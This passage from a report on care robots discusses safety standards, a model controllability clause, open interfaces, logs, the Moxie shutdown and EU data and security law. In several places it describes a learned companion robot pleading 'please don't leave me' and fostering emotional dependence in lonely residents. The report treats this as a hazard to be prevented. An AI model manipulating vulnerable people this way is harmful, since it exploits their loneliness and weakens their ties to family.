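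The objection still has some force for conversational robots, which may be the ones lonely residents would enjoy most. Winfield conceded that proper assurance would slow development. For these robots, a regulator could permit limited use under supervision while the evidence accumulates. Britain already has such a scheme for medical devices, AI Airlock, which opened applications for its third phase in October 2026, according to Gowling WLG. In a similar care scheme, 20 homes could each use one robot with the same frozen software. At 40 interactions per robot a day, the homes would together reach 3,000 interactions in four days and could spend the rest of a three-month trial looking for slower effects, such as residents ringing their families less often.

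## Technical standards for care robots

Twenty care homes can pool their test results only if they all test in the same way. A standard is a written agreement on such matters. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) quotes a description of standards as "consensus-based agreed-upon ways of doing things". The Potsdam citizens called standards indispensable for care robots. Existing standards cover how to stop a robot in some detail, but hardly cover what it learns.

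### How a voluntary text gains legal force

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. Its technical committees write the standards, and any national body interested in a subject may send representatives to the relevant committee. The national bodies comment and vote on a draft before publication. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, as ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* explains, so a maker can ignore every "should" and still claim to meet the standard.

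ISO standards are voluntary. However, the European Commission can ask the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard that supports a particular law. Once the Commission cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Manufacturers may show compliance in another way, but without this presumption.

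ISO 13482, the main safety standard for care robots, has been harmonised under the old Machinery Directive since July 2014, but the resulting presumption of conformity has limits. ISO points out that, according to the European edition, other requirements and other directives may apply to the same product. A certificate that a robot's wheels and batteries are safe does not show that its conversation is harmless.

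### ISO 13482 and its revision

The current edition of ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), concentrates on three types of robot: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots such as exoskeletons, and robots that carry people. It excludes toys and medical devices. A wheeled robot that brings drinks fits the first type, but a talking tabletop robot does not clearly fit any of them. Makers use the standard in care. *Co-Robots as Care Robots* (2020) gives compliance with it as one reason to consider the care robot Lio safe.

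The standard covers hazards from batteries, collisions and incorrect autonomous decisions, among others. It also has clauses on stopping, speed, limits on where the robot may move, and user interface design.

ISO has been revising the standard. The 2024 draft covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots in personal and professional use, so it would more clearly include a tabletop companion. According to its foreword, the committee removed the clauses on robots that carry people, expanded those on wearable robots, and added clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts.

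The draft requires the maker to determine how reliable each safety function must be, based on how severe an injury could be, how likely the hazardous event is and whether the person could avoid the harm. Suppose a robot rolls towards a resident with a walking frame. Unlike an engineer, she cannot step aside, and she is more likely to break a hip. If the maker estimates these risks honestly, the robot will need a more reliable stop in the care home than in the engineer's office. The standard can therefore take frailty into account even where it does not mention frail people.

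Neither the 2014 edition nor the 2024 draft has a clause heading on learning. The closest is the clause on autonomous decisions and actions, which takes up about one page of the 124-page draft. A clause like this can deal with a single bad decision, such as mistaking a glass door for an open corridor. It is less suited to a robot whose decisions shift over several months, even though each one is acceptable.

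### What critics say the standard overlooks

Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, argue that the 2014 edition cannot guarantee safety in public because it has no requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. It implicitly treats a street as having the same hazards as a household or an office. The researchers name three differences: crowds, social rules such as how close to come to a stranger, and people who misbehave towards the robot.

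Much of this applies to the lounge of a care home as well as to a street. At coffee time, a robot may have to pass between residents and visitors, most of whom never agreed to its presence. A child may climb on it, and a frightened resident may hit it with her stick.

The draft revision extends to professional use, but none of its headings concerns crowds, bystanders or misbehaviour. Its collision rules should protect visitors as well as the user, so it probably addresses part of the criticism, but it does not seem to address the rest. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) still found few, if any, applicable standards for robots in public spaces.

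They also explain that industrial safety tests are based on the unstated assumption that the people near the machine are healthy working adults who have been told about the risks. For a park-cleaning robot, the team therefore built its own test objects, including simple dummies of a five-year-old child standing and squatting. Care homes would need others, such as a dummy of a person bent over a walking frame. The standard for driverless industrial trucks already includes a test piece for a person lying down, which can represent someone who has fallen.

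A second criticism concerns differences between users. Eduard Fosch-Villaronga and Hadassah Drukarch examined ISO 13482 with lower-limb exoskeletons, robots that people strap on to help them walk. They concluded that gender, age, health and body shape can be critical to safety, and that standards that ignore these factors can lead to harm (Universiteit Leiden, 2023). In one week of their tests at a hospital in Madrid, the adjustable exoskeleton did not fit three of the 16 volunteers, so a device can evidently meet a standard and still exclude people.

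The sample was small, and hip fit is irrelevant to a talking robot. Such a robot still has to suit its user's hearing, speech and reach, or it will not work for people like the bedridden man with the hoarse voice described earlier.

The 2014 edition says that it serves users "irrespective of age or capability". This inclusive-sounding phrase can also mean that everyone gets the same requirements. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) notes that the standard recognises that children, older people and pregnant women deserve special consideration, but takes no significant steps to provide it. The draft revision has no heading on these groups and does not mention them in its list of main changes. This criticism still stands unless the final text contains more than its outline suggests.

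*Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), which reports on community discussions about wellbeing robots, observes that ISO 13482 does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. This may be slightly too harsh, because the 2014 edition has a clause on stress, posture and usage, and the draft has a separate subclause on mental stress, though it is only about a page long. Participants wanted makers to test robots extensively with a diverse range of people and to build in measures against inappropriate behaviour, which goes well beyond limiting stress.

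### Standards for performance, operators, ethics and failure

Four other standards cover parts of the problem that ISO 13482 leaves out, but none is mainly about controlling learned behaviour.

IEC's *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (IEC 63310, January 2025) covers robots for active assisted living (AAL), meaning technology that helps people live independently in a connected home. AAL services include monitoring, communication support and help with activities and mobility. The standard sets criteria for how well a robot performs such functions and expressly excludes safety. According to DIN, it is meant to build users' characteristics and needs into the design, testing and certification of the robots. This is the clearest reference to vulnerable users in any of these standards. A robot could be excellent at reminding people to drink and still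 have a poor emergency stop, so a buyer needs evidence of both performance and safety.

ISO 31101, published in 2023, is for organisations that provide services with robots. *Trust and Safety* (2021) still lists a working draft on this subject among ISO's projects. The standard requires a safety management system, in which the organisation plans how to run the robots safely, assigns responsibilities, checks whether its measures work and corrects them if they don't. For a care home, one of those measures would be having enough staff at night to answer the alerts, which the robot's maker cannot guarantee.

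BS 8611 is a British guide to ethical hazards, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023. *Robot Accident Investigation* calls the first edition probably the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The guide explains how designers can assess and reduce a robot's ethical risks. For example, the designers of a companion robot could list emotional dependence as a hazard, ask what in the software might encourage it, and remove the reward for long conversations. Because BS 8611 is guidance and not a code of practice, nobody can fail a robot for breaching it.

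IEEE 7009, published in 2024, covers fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It belongs to a series on ethics and human values from IEEE, an international association of engineers, which had set up 13 working groups for the series by 2020. IEEE originally wanted the standard to provide procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely. Such procedures are useful for a robot that loses its network connection in a corridor, but its designers still have to work out for themselves which states are safe.

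### European standards in 2026

The revised ISO 13482 is also meant to support European law. One annex of the draft relates it to the old Machinery Directive and another to the Machinery Regulation. According to ISO, the draft responds to two European Commission requests, M/396 for the directive and M/605 for the regulation.

The revision of the standard has been slow. ISO confirmed the 2014 edition in 2020, put the new draft to a vote from August to November 2024, and registered the final draft in July 2025. The European entry gave 22 March 2026 as the publication date, but in June 2026 ISO still listed the text as awaiting formal approval. Even after publication, the presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

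The 2014 edition's presumption of conformity relates to the old directive, so makers cannot simply carry it over when the Machinery Regulation replaces that directive in January 2027. If the new edition is not cited, they can still sell robots but have to show compliance by other means. Even if it is cited, it may give makers of learning robots little help with the rules on self-evolving behaviour, since the draft has no clause devoted to such behaviour.

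ISO is also working on ISO 25874, a standard with safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. According to ISO's summary, the draft recognises that people of any age or ability may use service robots. It is still a working draft, which is an early stage, so it will not help makers by January.

Standards for the AI Act are late too. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, with an original deadline of April 2025. This delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus. The standards bodies cannot finish the standards for AI that is high-risk only as part of a machine until the Commission has adapted machinery law.

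### Whether "always controllable" can become testable

Given these gaps, a standard on controllability itself could be worth having. It would turn the Potsdam demand into something a laboratory or care home can test. It would work only if experts can specify what controllability requires, measure it, and check it on imported robots as well as European ones.

The specification is feasible, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 already supplies much of the vocabulary. However, no finite number of tests can prove that a robot will always stop. A standard can instead list the conditions in which it must stop, such as in every operating mode, after losing its network connection and during an update, and set a failure rate that the tests have to rule out. An inspector could check this, although the citizens might find it less reassuring than "always".

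There is also evidence that people can measure part of the human control over a robot. Memmesheimer and colleagues assessed three robots over three years: one that picked up litter in a park, one that swept a pedestrian underpass, and a Pepper that recommended books in a library. Everyone involved agreed that each robot should have a working emergency stop. The safety experts could judge tests of the stop as pass or fail, but they could not judge the quality of a conversation that way.

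Takeover is more awkward because each home has to measure it with its own staff, but a standard could still prescribe the method.

A tester can check rollback on a copy by teaching it a harmless habit, such as greeting people twice, then restoring the earlier state and seeing whether the habit has gone. The test report must identify the exact version of everything that can change. Memmesheimer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically record their robots' software versions, which limits how exactly others could repeat their tests. For a robot that learns every night, test results without such a record would be almost useless.

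The main problem with imported robots is their software. A laboratory in Germany can test the stop button on a robot from Shenzhen as easily as on one from Munich. Such tests would be valuable because an importer cannot assume that the home market required them; *Co-Robots as Care Robots* suggested in 2020 that care robots faced fewer obstacles in countries such as China. But the laboratory cannot test future software updates sent from a server abroad. The standard would therefore have to require makers to identify each software version, keep old versions available and repeat the relevant tests before an update. Without this commitment from the maker, an importer could not claim that the robot meets the standard, even if it had passed every test on arrival.

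### A model clause

An invented clause might read as follows:

After any stop command, the robot shall end all driven movement within 1 second. It shall fall silent within 5 seconds after a normal stop and within 1 second after an emergency stop. These limits shall apply in every operating mode and without a network connection. When the robot asks a person to take over, a member of staff shall have control within 60 seconds. The operator shall demonstrate this in 59 consecutive drills spread over all shifts, and the robot shall not lead residents anywhere until the operator has done so. Every day, the robot shall save separate copies of its model, learned estimates, memory, settings and rules, and keep them for 90 days. The operator shall be able to restore any copy within 24 hours of deciding to do so, and the robot shall not learn between that decision and the restoration.

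The first paragraph is the easiest to test. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels at most half a metre in the one second allowed for stopping. If that is too far in a crowded lounge, the home can limit the robot's speed to 0.3 metres per second, which reduces the distance to at most 30 centimetres. Five seconds is enough time to play the recorded closing sentence suggested earlier.

The second paragraph requires 59 drills, as many as for the stop button, and they have to resemble real nights. The home from the earlier example, where the carer needed more than three minutes to take over, would rightly fail and be barred from letting its robot lead residents. But even in a home that just passes, a resident could reach the exit before the carer takes over. If the software needs 5 seconds to notice the wrong turning and the carer then takes the full 60 seconds allowed, she has control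 5 seconds after the resident in that example reached the exit.

The standard should instead prescribe how to calculate the limit. The limit is the shortest time in which a resident could reach a danger, minus the time the robot needs to notice that something is wrong. In this home, that is 55 seconds, and a sensible manager would subtract a few more for safety. In a home with a locked exit, it might be several minutes. For public robots, Memmesheimer and colleagues similarly recommend a shared procedure for choosing and documenting measures, with safety as a mandatory part, rather than one fixed set for every robot.

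The 90-day retention period in the third paragraph is also debatable. If a daughter realises at Christmas that her mother stopped ringing her in August, the last copy from before the change will already have been deleted. Keeping everything for two years would solve this, but the copies of the memory contain private conversations that the resident may want deleted. The home could keep the learned estimates and settings for two years and the memory for 90 days. If the resident asks for a conversation to be deleted, someone must also delete it from the saved copies, or a rollback will restore it.

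The clause also has to be split between two kinds of standard, because a maker can guarantee the stop time and the saved copies, but only the operator can guarantee that somebody is close enough to take over. The second paragraph therefore belongs in a standard for operators, such as ISO 31101.

### Objections to standardising control

The robot that learned to say "please don't leave me" could meet every requirement in the clause. It stops within a second, a carer can take it over and its old versions are safely stored, but it keeps pleading because nobody has used these controls. Critics can fairly say that the clause regulates what engineers know how to measure and misses the harm residents are most likely to suffer.

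Thresholds for social harm are hard to set. Even for collisions, the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 states that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on limits for pain or injury existed at the time. For loneliness, there is no comparable unit. In the library, the Pepper robot stayed attached to its charger, so the safety experts had hardly anything to test. The problems were in the conversation: long waits, misunderstandings by the language model, and a gaze that sometimes turned to bystanders instead of the person speaking. The panel members rated such matters with questionnaires, but visitors who used the robot spontaneously did not fill one in.

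A standard can limit behaviour that leads to harm without measuring the harm. It could allow a robot to repeat a request only once after a refusal and forbid it to object when someone leaves. An inspector can count repetitions without knowing how sad they make anyone. Makers will find ways around such limits, and the same limit on repetitions will suit some residents better than others. Still, these rules would catch the crudest cases, including a robot that pleads.

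Critics also doubt standards that prescribe a process, because following a process does not guarantee a good outcome. A care home can hold its safety meetings, complete every form its management system requires and still leave one carer alone with ten robots. A designer can carry out an ethical risk assessment, rate the risk of emotional dependence as low and change nothing. The risk is greater if relatives take a certificate to mean that somebody has checked the outcome.

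This is a good reason to add tests to process standards, but not to drop the standards. Tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of, while a process for reviewing incidents can also pick up unexpected ones. The process also leaves records that are useful later. If the maker rated dependence as a low risk and five homes have since reported residents who no longer ring their families, the written assessment shows what the maker got wrong and makes it harder to claim that nobody could have considered the problem.

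The last objection is that engineers and companies are better placed to attend standards committees than care workers or people with dementia, even though questions such as whether 60 seconds is an acceptable wait are partly moral. The work takes years, and the drafts are long and technical. National bodies had twelve weeks to vote on the 2024 draft. The published 2014 edition is 79 pages long and costs 204 Swiss francs, which few residents' families would pay.

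Supporters can point out that consumer organisations take part in European standardisation with some EU funding. These organisations can argue for readable labels and reachable buttons, but they seldom have direct experience of dementia care. A committee could also build on the Potsdam conference by putting its draft to a similar group that includes care workers and relatives, and by trying out the proposed stop button with residents who cannot follow a discussion. The group could tell the committee how long a frightened person can reasonably be expected to wait for help, without having to judge the circuit diagrams.

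## Open technical interfaces

Demand 17 of the Potsdam declaration calls for standards for open interfaces. The citizens wanted them mainly so that machines from different makers could work together. The same interfaces could also let people stop a robot, check what it has learned or keep it running without its maker.

### What makes an interface open

If a robot has an open interface, its maker publishes how other companies' products can connect to it. The description might state which message makes the robot stop, who may send it and what reply to expect. A care home could then buy a stop button from another company or connect the robot to its existing alarm system.

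Open-source software has public code that anyone may change under the terms of a licence, but it does not guarantee an open interface. A robot can run largely on open-source software and still accept commands only from its maker's server. A maker can also keep its code secret but publish a complete list of commands, which is more useful than the code to a nurse who wants the robot to stop.

Data export gives people even less control. If a care home can download last month's conversations between the robot and a resident, the resident's daughter may find out why her mother has stopped ringing her, but nobody can use the file to change what the robot does that evening.

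An open interface may cover less than a buyer expects. The maker might let others read the robot's battery level but not the reasons for its decisions. An update could also remove a command. Before buying, a care home should ask which commands and data the interface covers and how long the maker will support them.

### Robots, doors and lifts

In the declaration published by Universität Potsdam, the citizens point out that a mobile robot needs a route without stairs or thresholds and must exchange electronic signals with lifts and door openers. They believe this dependence on the building noticeably restricts the use of robots today.

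Without a common standard, the number of connections grows quickly. Suppose a home has four robots from different makers, three door and lift systems, and two systems for care records. If each robot needs its own link to each of the other five systems, somebody has to write and maintain 20 links. With a common standard, each of the nine products needs only one interface.

Open-RMF, free software that grew out of a hospital project in Singapore, provides such a common layer for robots, doors and lifts. When a robot needs to pass through a door, its software sends a request to Open-RMF, which forwards it to the door's controller and reports when the door is open. If two robots need the same door, it stays open until both have released it. Open-RMF can plan the routes of some robots, only pause and resume others, and only read the position of the rest. A home that wants to stop robots through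 this layer therefore needs robots that Open-RMF can at least pause.

The most important building block for documentation is FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7 for exchanging health records. It divides a record into standard units, such as a patient, an observation or a device. A reminder robot could send an entry stating that it offered a resident a drink at 15:10, and the record system could display the entry for any make of robot. The entry should name the robot as its source and must not state that the resident drank when the robot only offered the drink. FHIR can record this distinction, but it cannot check whether the robot applied it correctly.

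The citizens want no messages to be lost in this exchange. A lost stop command can be dangerous, while losing a message about a drink is a nuisance.

### Stopping a robot from outside

Many robots run on ROS 2, open-source software for building robots. It divides a robot's software into small programs that exchange messages. One program might publish the robot's position, while another steers it towards a goal. A monitoring program from a different company can read the position, compare it with a map and send the steering program a request to cancel the journey if the robot approaches an unlocked exit.

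In ROS 2, a request to cancel an action is useful, but it is not an emergency stop. The program carrying out the action can reject the request. The request also travels through the same software that may have gone wrong.

A safer design lets the robot move only while it receives permission from an external system. In an invented example, an independent computer tracks the robot's position and sends it a permission signal five times a second. If the robot turns into the corridor with the unlocked exit, the computer stops sending. After three missed signals, or 0.6 seconds, a separate circuit on the robot stops the wheels and the computer alerts a carer. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot travels 30 centimetres before it begins to brake. The robot also stops if the network fails, because the signals no longer reach it.

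The drawback is that the robot sometimes stops needlessly. The computer sends five signals a second, or 432,000 a day. If the wireless network loses 1 percent of them at random, the chance of losing three in a row is about one in a million, so the robot would stop needlessly every two or three days. Waiting for five missing signals would make such stops extremely rare, but the robot would travel half a metre before braking. Real networks tend to lose signals in bursts, for instance behind a thick wall, so the home would have to measure the losses on its own network.

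A computer mounted on the robot and connected by cable would avoid the wireless problem, but it needs a suitable socket. The 2021 standard ISO 22166-1 sets general requirements for building service robots from hardware and software modules that fit together, but it does not specify every plug and message format, so two modules that follow it may still need an adapter.

### Logs that other people can read

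A stop function lets people interrupt what the robot is doing now, but to find out what it has been doing for the past six weeks, they need a log in a format they can read without the manufacturer's help.

Winfield, who argued that learning invalidates a robot's certification, proposed such a format with van Maris and colleagues in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Their draft open standard describes a device or software module that works like an aircraft's flight recorder. It securely records data from the robot's sensors and actuators (the parts that move it), along with the control software's decisions, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident or near miss. If a robot knocks a resident over, for example, they could check whether it failed to detect her or detected her but kept moving.

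The researchers offered the draft for discussion, and it has no official status. An earlier paper, *Robot Accident Investigation*, describes a plan to try the approach in staged accidents, with volunteers playing victims, witnesses and investigators. Such trials can test whether a record helps people find the cause of a fall, but they are less suited to studying a habit that builds up over months without an accident.

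A much simpler log might be enough to detect slow drift. The lonely resident's robot could record the date and type of each conversation opening, and a program in the care home could notify a carer if a week passes without a suggestion to ring the daughter. Ten homes could share this program, but only if their robots label conversation openings the same way.

### A profile the resident can take with her

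An open interface could let a resident, or someone entitled to act for her, see and change the entries in her profile, which contains what the robot has stored or inferred about her. If she tells a carer that the robot keeps mentioning her late husband, the carer could open the profile and delete the entry that lists him as her favourite subject. The interface should confirm the deletion only once the entry has also gone from summaries, saved copies and the maker's servers.

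If the resident moves to a home with a different make of robot, she may want to take her preferences with her. Preferences such as a slow voice, reminders in the late afternoon and no talk of hospitals are easy to transfer, but learned estimates are not. The earlier example's value of 7.8 for "please don't leave me" would be useless in a robot with different phrases, and transferring it would pass on a bad habit. A common format should therefore record preferences as plain statements, each with a date and a note on whether the resident stated it, a carer set it or a robot inferred it.

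The date matters because people change. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction, warns that keeping data indefinitely increases privacy risk and entrenches outdated assumptions about the user. It treats selective forgetting as a task for the whole time the robot is in use, not only the end. A resident who avoided talk of hospitals after an operation may be happy to discuss them a year later, so a new care home should review the profile with her before loading it.

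### When the maker closes down

A robot that depends on its maker's servers can suddenly stop working if the maker goes bankrupt. The best-known case is Moxie, a small talking robot for children aged five to ten. It cost $799 and needed a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud, Axios reported in *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (December 2024). Its American maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn. The company expected the robots to stop working within days and offered no refunds.

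Embodied told customers in its *Closing FAQs* that its terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice. Repairs and the parents' app would end as well. The company promised to delete all personal data when it dissolved, but a buyer of the business would receive the data and decide how to use them. So parents could not know who would end up with the record of what their children had told the robot.

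In heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, the psychologist Marion Kern says that autistic children in particular see robots as friends, and that a robot's sudden failure can become a serious problem for them.

Embodied also told customers, too pessimistically, that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally. Later that December, AppleInsider's *moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* reported on a plan to keep the robots running, and Embodied then released OpenMoxie, software that replaces the company's servers with a computer in the owner's home. When a child speaks, the robot sends the sound to this computer, which uses OpenAI's paid service to turn it into text and compose a reply, then sends the reply back for Moxie to speak.

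According to the instructions in DeSciL's copy of the *OpenMoxie* project, much of Moxie's content still works, including the daily missions and reading, but some newer activities are missing. Parents can now control some of Moxie's behaviour by setting the schedule, excluding activities their child dislikes and writing simple conversations.

But OpenMoxie did not reach every owner. According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, owners had to install a final update before the servers closed, by 30 January 2025 at the latest. The company offered no warranty or support and referred questions to an internet forum. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* notes that many owners may have missed the deadline or been unable to complete the setup, which involves typing commands into a terminal. Families still depend on a cloud service, now OpenAI's, although a programmer could adapt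 the public code to another provider.

A second closure showed the value of the local software. Moxie returned to the market in 2025 under a new owner, but Inc. Russia reports that this company later closed too and advised users to delete their data and switch to OpenMoxie.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed 72 adults in the United States a four-minute video of children reacting to the shutdown, then asked them who was responsible for the children's distress. Participants most often blamed the company, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. Some wanted robots to keep basic functions without the internet. Supporters and opponents of continuing the service were almost equal in number. Opponents mentioned business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependence. The video may have increased support for continuation, since it showed only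 distressed children.

Yang and colleagues describe OpenMoxie as damage control that shifted the company's crisis onto families. Their criticism of the late notice and the technical difficulty is fair. Still, the replacement, though awkward, gave some families options, including letting a child say goodbye over several weeks.

Care homes face the same risk. Six Degrees of Robotics also reports the collapse of Aldebaran, the maker of Nao and Pepper. A home could require in its contract that reminders, settings and stop functions work without the maker's servers. The maker could also deposit the server software and instructions with a trustee, who would release them if the company closed. Once a year, the home should disconnect the robot from the internet for a day to see what still works.

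### Three prototypes

Researchers have rarely developed control platforms together with the people who would use them in care. *Cocreative Development of Robotic Interaction Systems for Health Care* (Müller and Jahn, 2024) searched for studies that had both developed and evaluated such a platform with its users. The search returned 419 results, but only three studies qualified. All three platforms were prototypes and were not for sale.

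One platform combined the small robot Misty II with separate apps for older people and their carers. Another was a web application for managing medication at home. The third gave each type of user different controls for the robot Care-O-bot 3. An older person at home could start tasks the robot did by itself, a relative elsewhere could guide it remotely, and a professional assistant could also deal with errors and emergencies. This matches the idea that different people should control different functions. The developers of this third platform claimed that it worked with all available service robots, but participants in the study used it for only an hour.

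The three studies had 299 participants in total, and only the Misty II study lasted for months, in two phases of three months each. Müller and Jahn found that the studies did not describe their test results in detail. With so few studies, a care home has little evidence on which controls its staff and residents could manage. Other platforms may exist, since the review excluded any that engineers had developed without users.

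### What European law requires by late 2026

Two European laws began to impose new duties on makers of connected robots in September 2026. One of them, the Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, has applied since September 2025. It lets users obtain the data their connected products generate, or have the company pass the data to a third party such as a repair firm. Makers must also build this access into products that reach the market after 12 September 2026. Users of these products must be able to get the data easily, securely and free of charge in a common machine-readable format, and directly from the product where relevant and technically feasible.

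This helps with logs, but the act gives no right to send commands, so it does not create an independent stop. It may not cover the learned profile either, because the recitals limit the duty to share to raw and pre-processed data. They exclude information that a company derives from these data through substantial further investment, for example with complex proprietary algorithms. The act also largely exempts products from small companies, and many makers of care robots may be small.

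The Data Act defines the "user" as whoever owns or rents the product or receives its related services. If the care home owns the robot, the home is the user, and a resident may have to rely on her rights under data protection law. Those rights let her take some of her data to another provider, though Yang and colleagues consider the technical means for doing so underdeveloped.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers the security of most products with a data connection, but not medical devices. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any security flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, starting with an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to sell products with secure default settings, limit opportunities for attack through external interfaces and let users permanently delete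 their data. They will also have to fix security flaws for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time.

A maker that is about to close and can no longer meet these duties will have to inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. This rule would have done little for Moxie's owners, because Embodied did announce its closure. Neither law requires a company that closes to keep its robots working or to publish the software that would let others keep them working.

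### Security, blame, privacy and trade secrets

An open interface gives attackers another way in. They could listen to residents, steer a robot into a walking frame or stop every robot in the building. ROS 2 can encrypt messages and check who sent them, but these protections are off by default. The OpenMoxie instructions, for example, describe a home setup that accepts anonymous connections, and note that this is generally a bad idea when a paid account is attached.

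Attackers can discover undocumented commands, and the care home has no way to check them, so keeping an interface secret does not make it secure. Limiting what each connection may do is better protection. The corridor monitor, for example, needs to read the robot's position and withhold permission to move, but it does not need the microphone. A lift needs none of this access. Small homes without technical staff would still be at risk, so makers should deliver the robot with all external connections switched off and let homes enable only those they need. The physical stop switch should work regardless of which connections are enabled.

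Combining products also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an accident. Suppose a lift door closes on a resident who is following a robot. The robot's log contains a request to hold the door, but the lift's log does not. If both companies log sent and received messages, investigators can see where the request disappeared. The robot and the lift also need synchronised clocks, because a difference of four seconds could make the request appear to have come after the door had closed.

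Parts that each work as described can be dangerous in combination. For instance, a lift may hold its door for 10 seconds when a resident with a walking frame needs 15. Logs alone cannot show who should have noticed this. The home should therefore name one company in the contract to test the whole arrangement and repeat the tests when any part changes. This does not replace the rules on liability, but it makes the companies less likely to leave testing to one another.

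The logs can harm residents. A record of every conversation may contain family quarrels, fears about dying and remarks about staff members who have access to it. The citizens' principle is to collect and transmit only necessary data and to delete it once nobody needs it. To count each week's suggestions to ring the daughter, the program needs the date and type of each opening, not the words. An accident investigation needs more detail, which the robot could keep encrypted and release only after an incident. Even sparse data, such as a list of night-time trips to the toilet, can reveal a good deal about someone's health.

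Makers object that an open interface would expose trade secrets and help competitors copy their robots. This is unconvincing for most commands, because a message that stops the wheels reveals nothing about how the robot learned to steer. The objection is stronger for detailed decision logs, which might let a rival work out how the software chooses between actions. The Data Act offers a compromise for the data it covers. The maker must identify the secrets and agree on safeguards with the user, such as confidentiality. It may withhold the data if they can't agree or if the user breaks the agreement. Otherwise, it may refuse only in exceptional cases where serious economic damage is highly likely.

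A similar arrangement could protect makers if the law required them to disclose what their robots are rewarded for. The inspector would have a duty of confidentiality, and the home would get only a plain statement that would tell a competitor little, for example that the robot earns points when a resident drinks.
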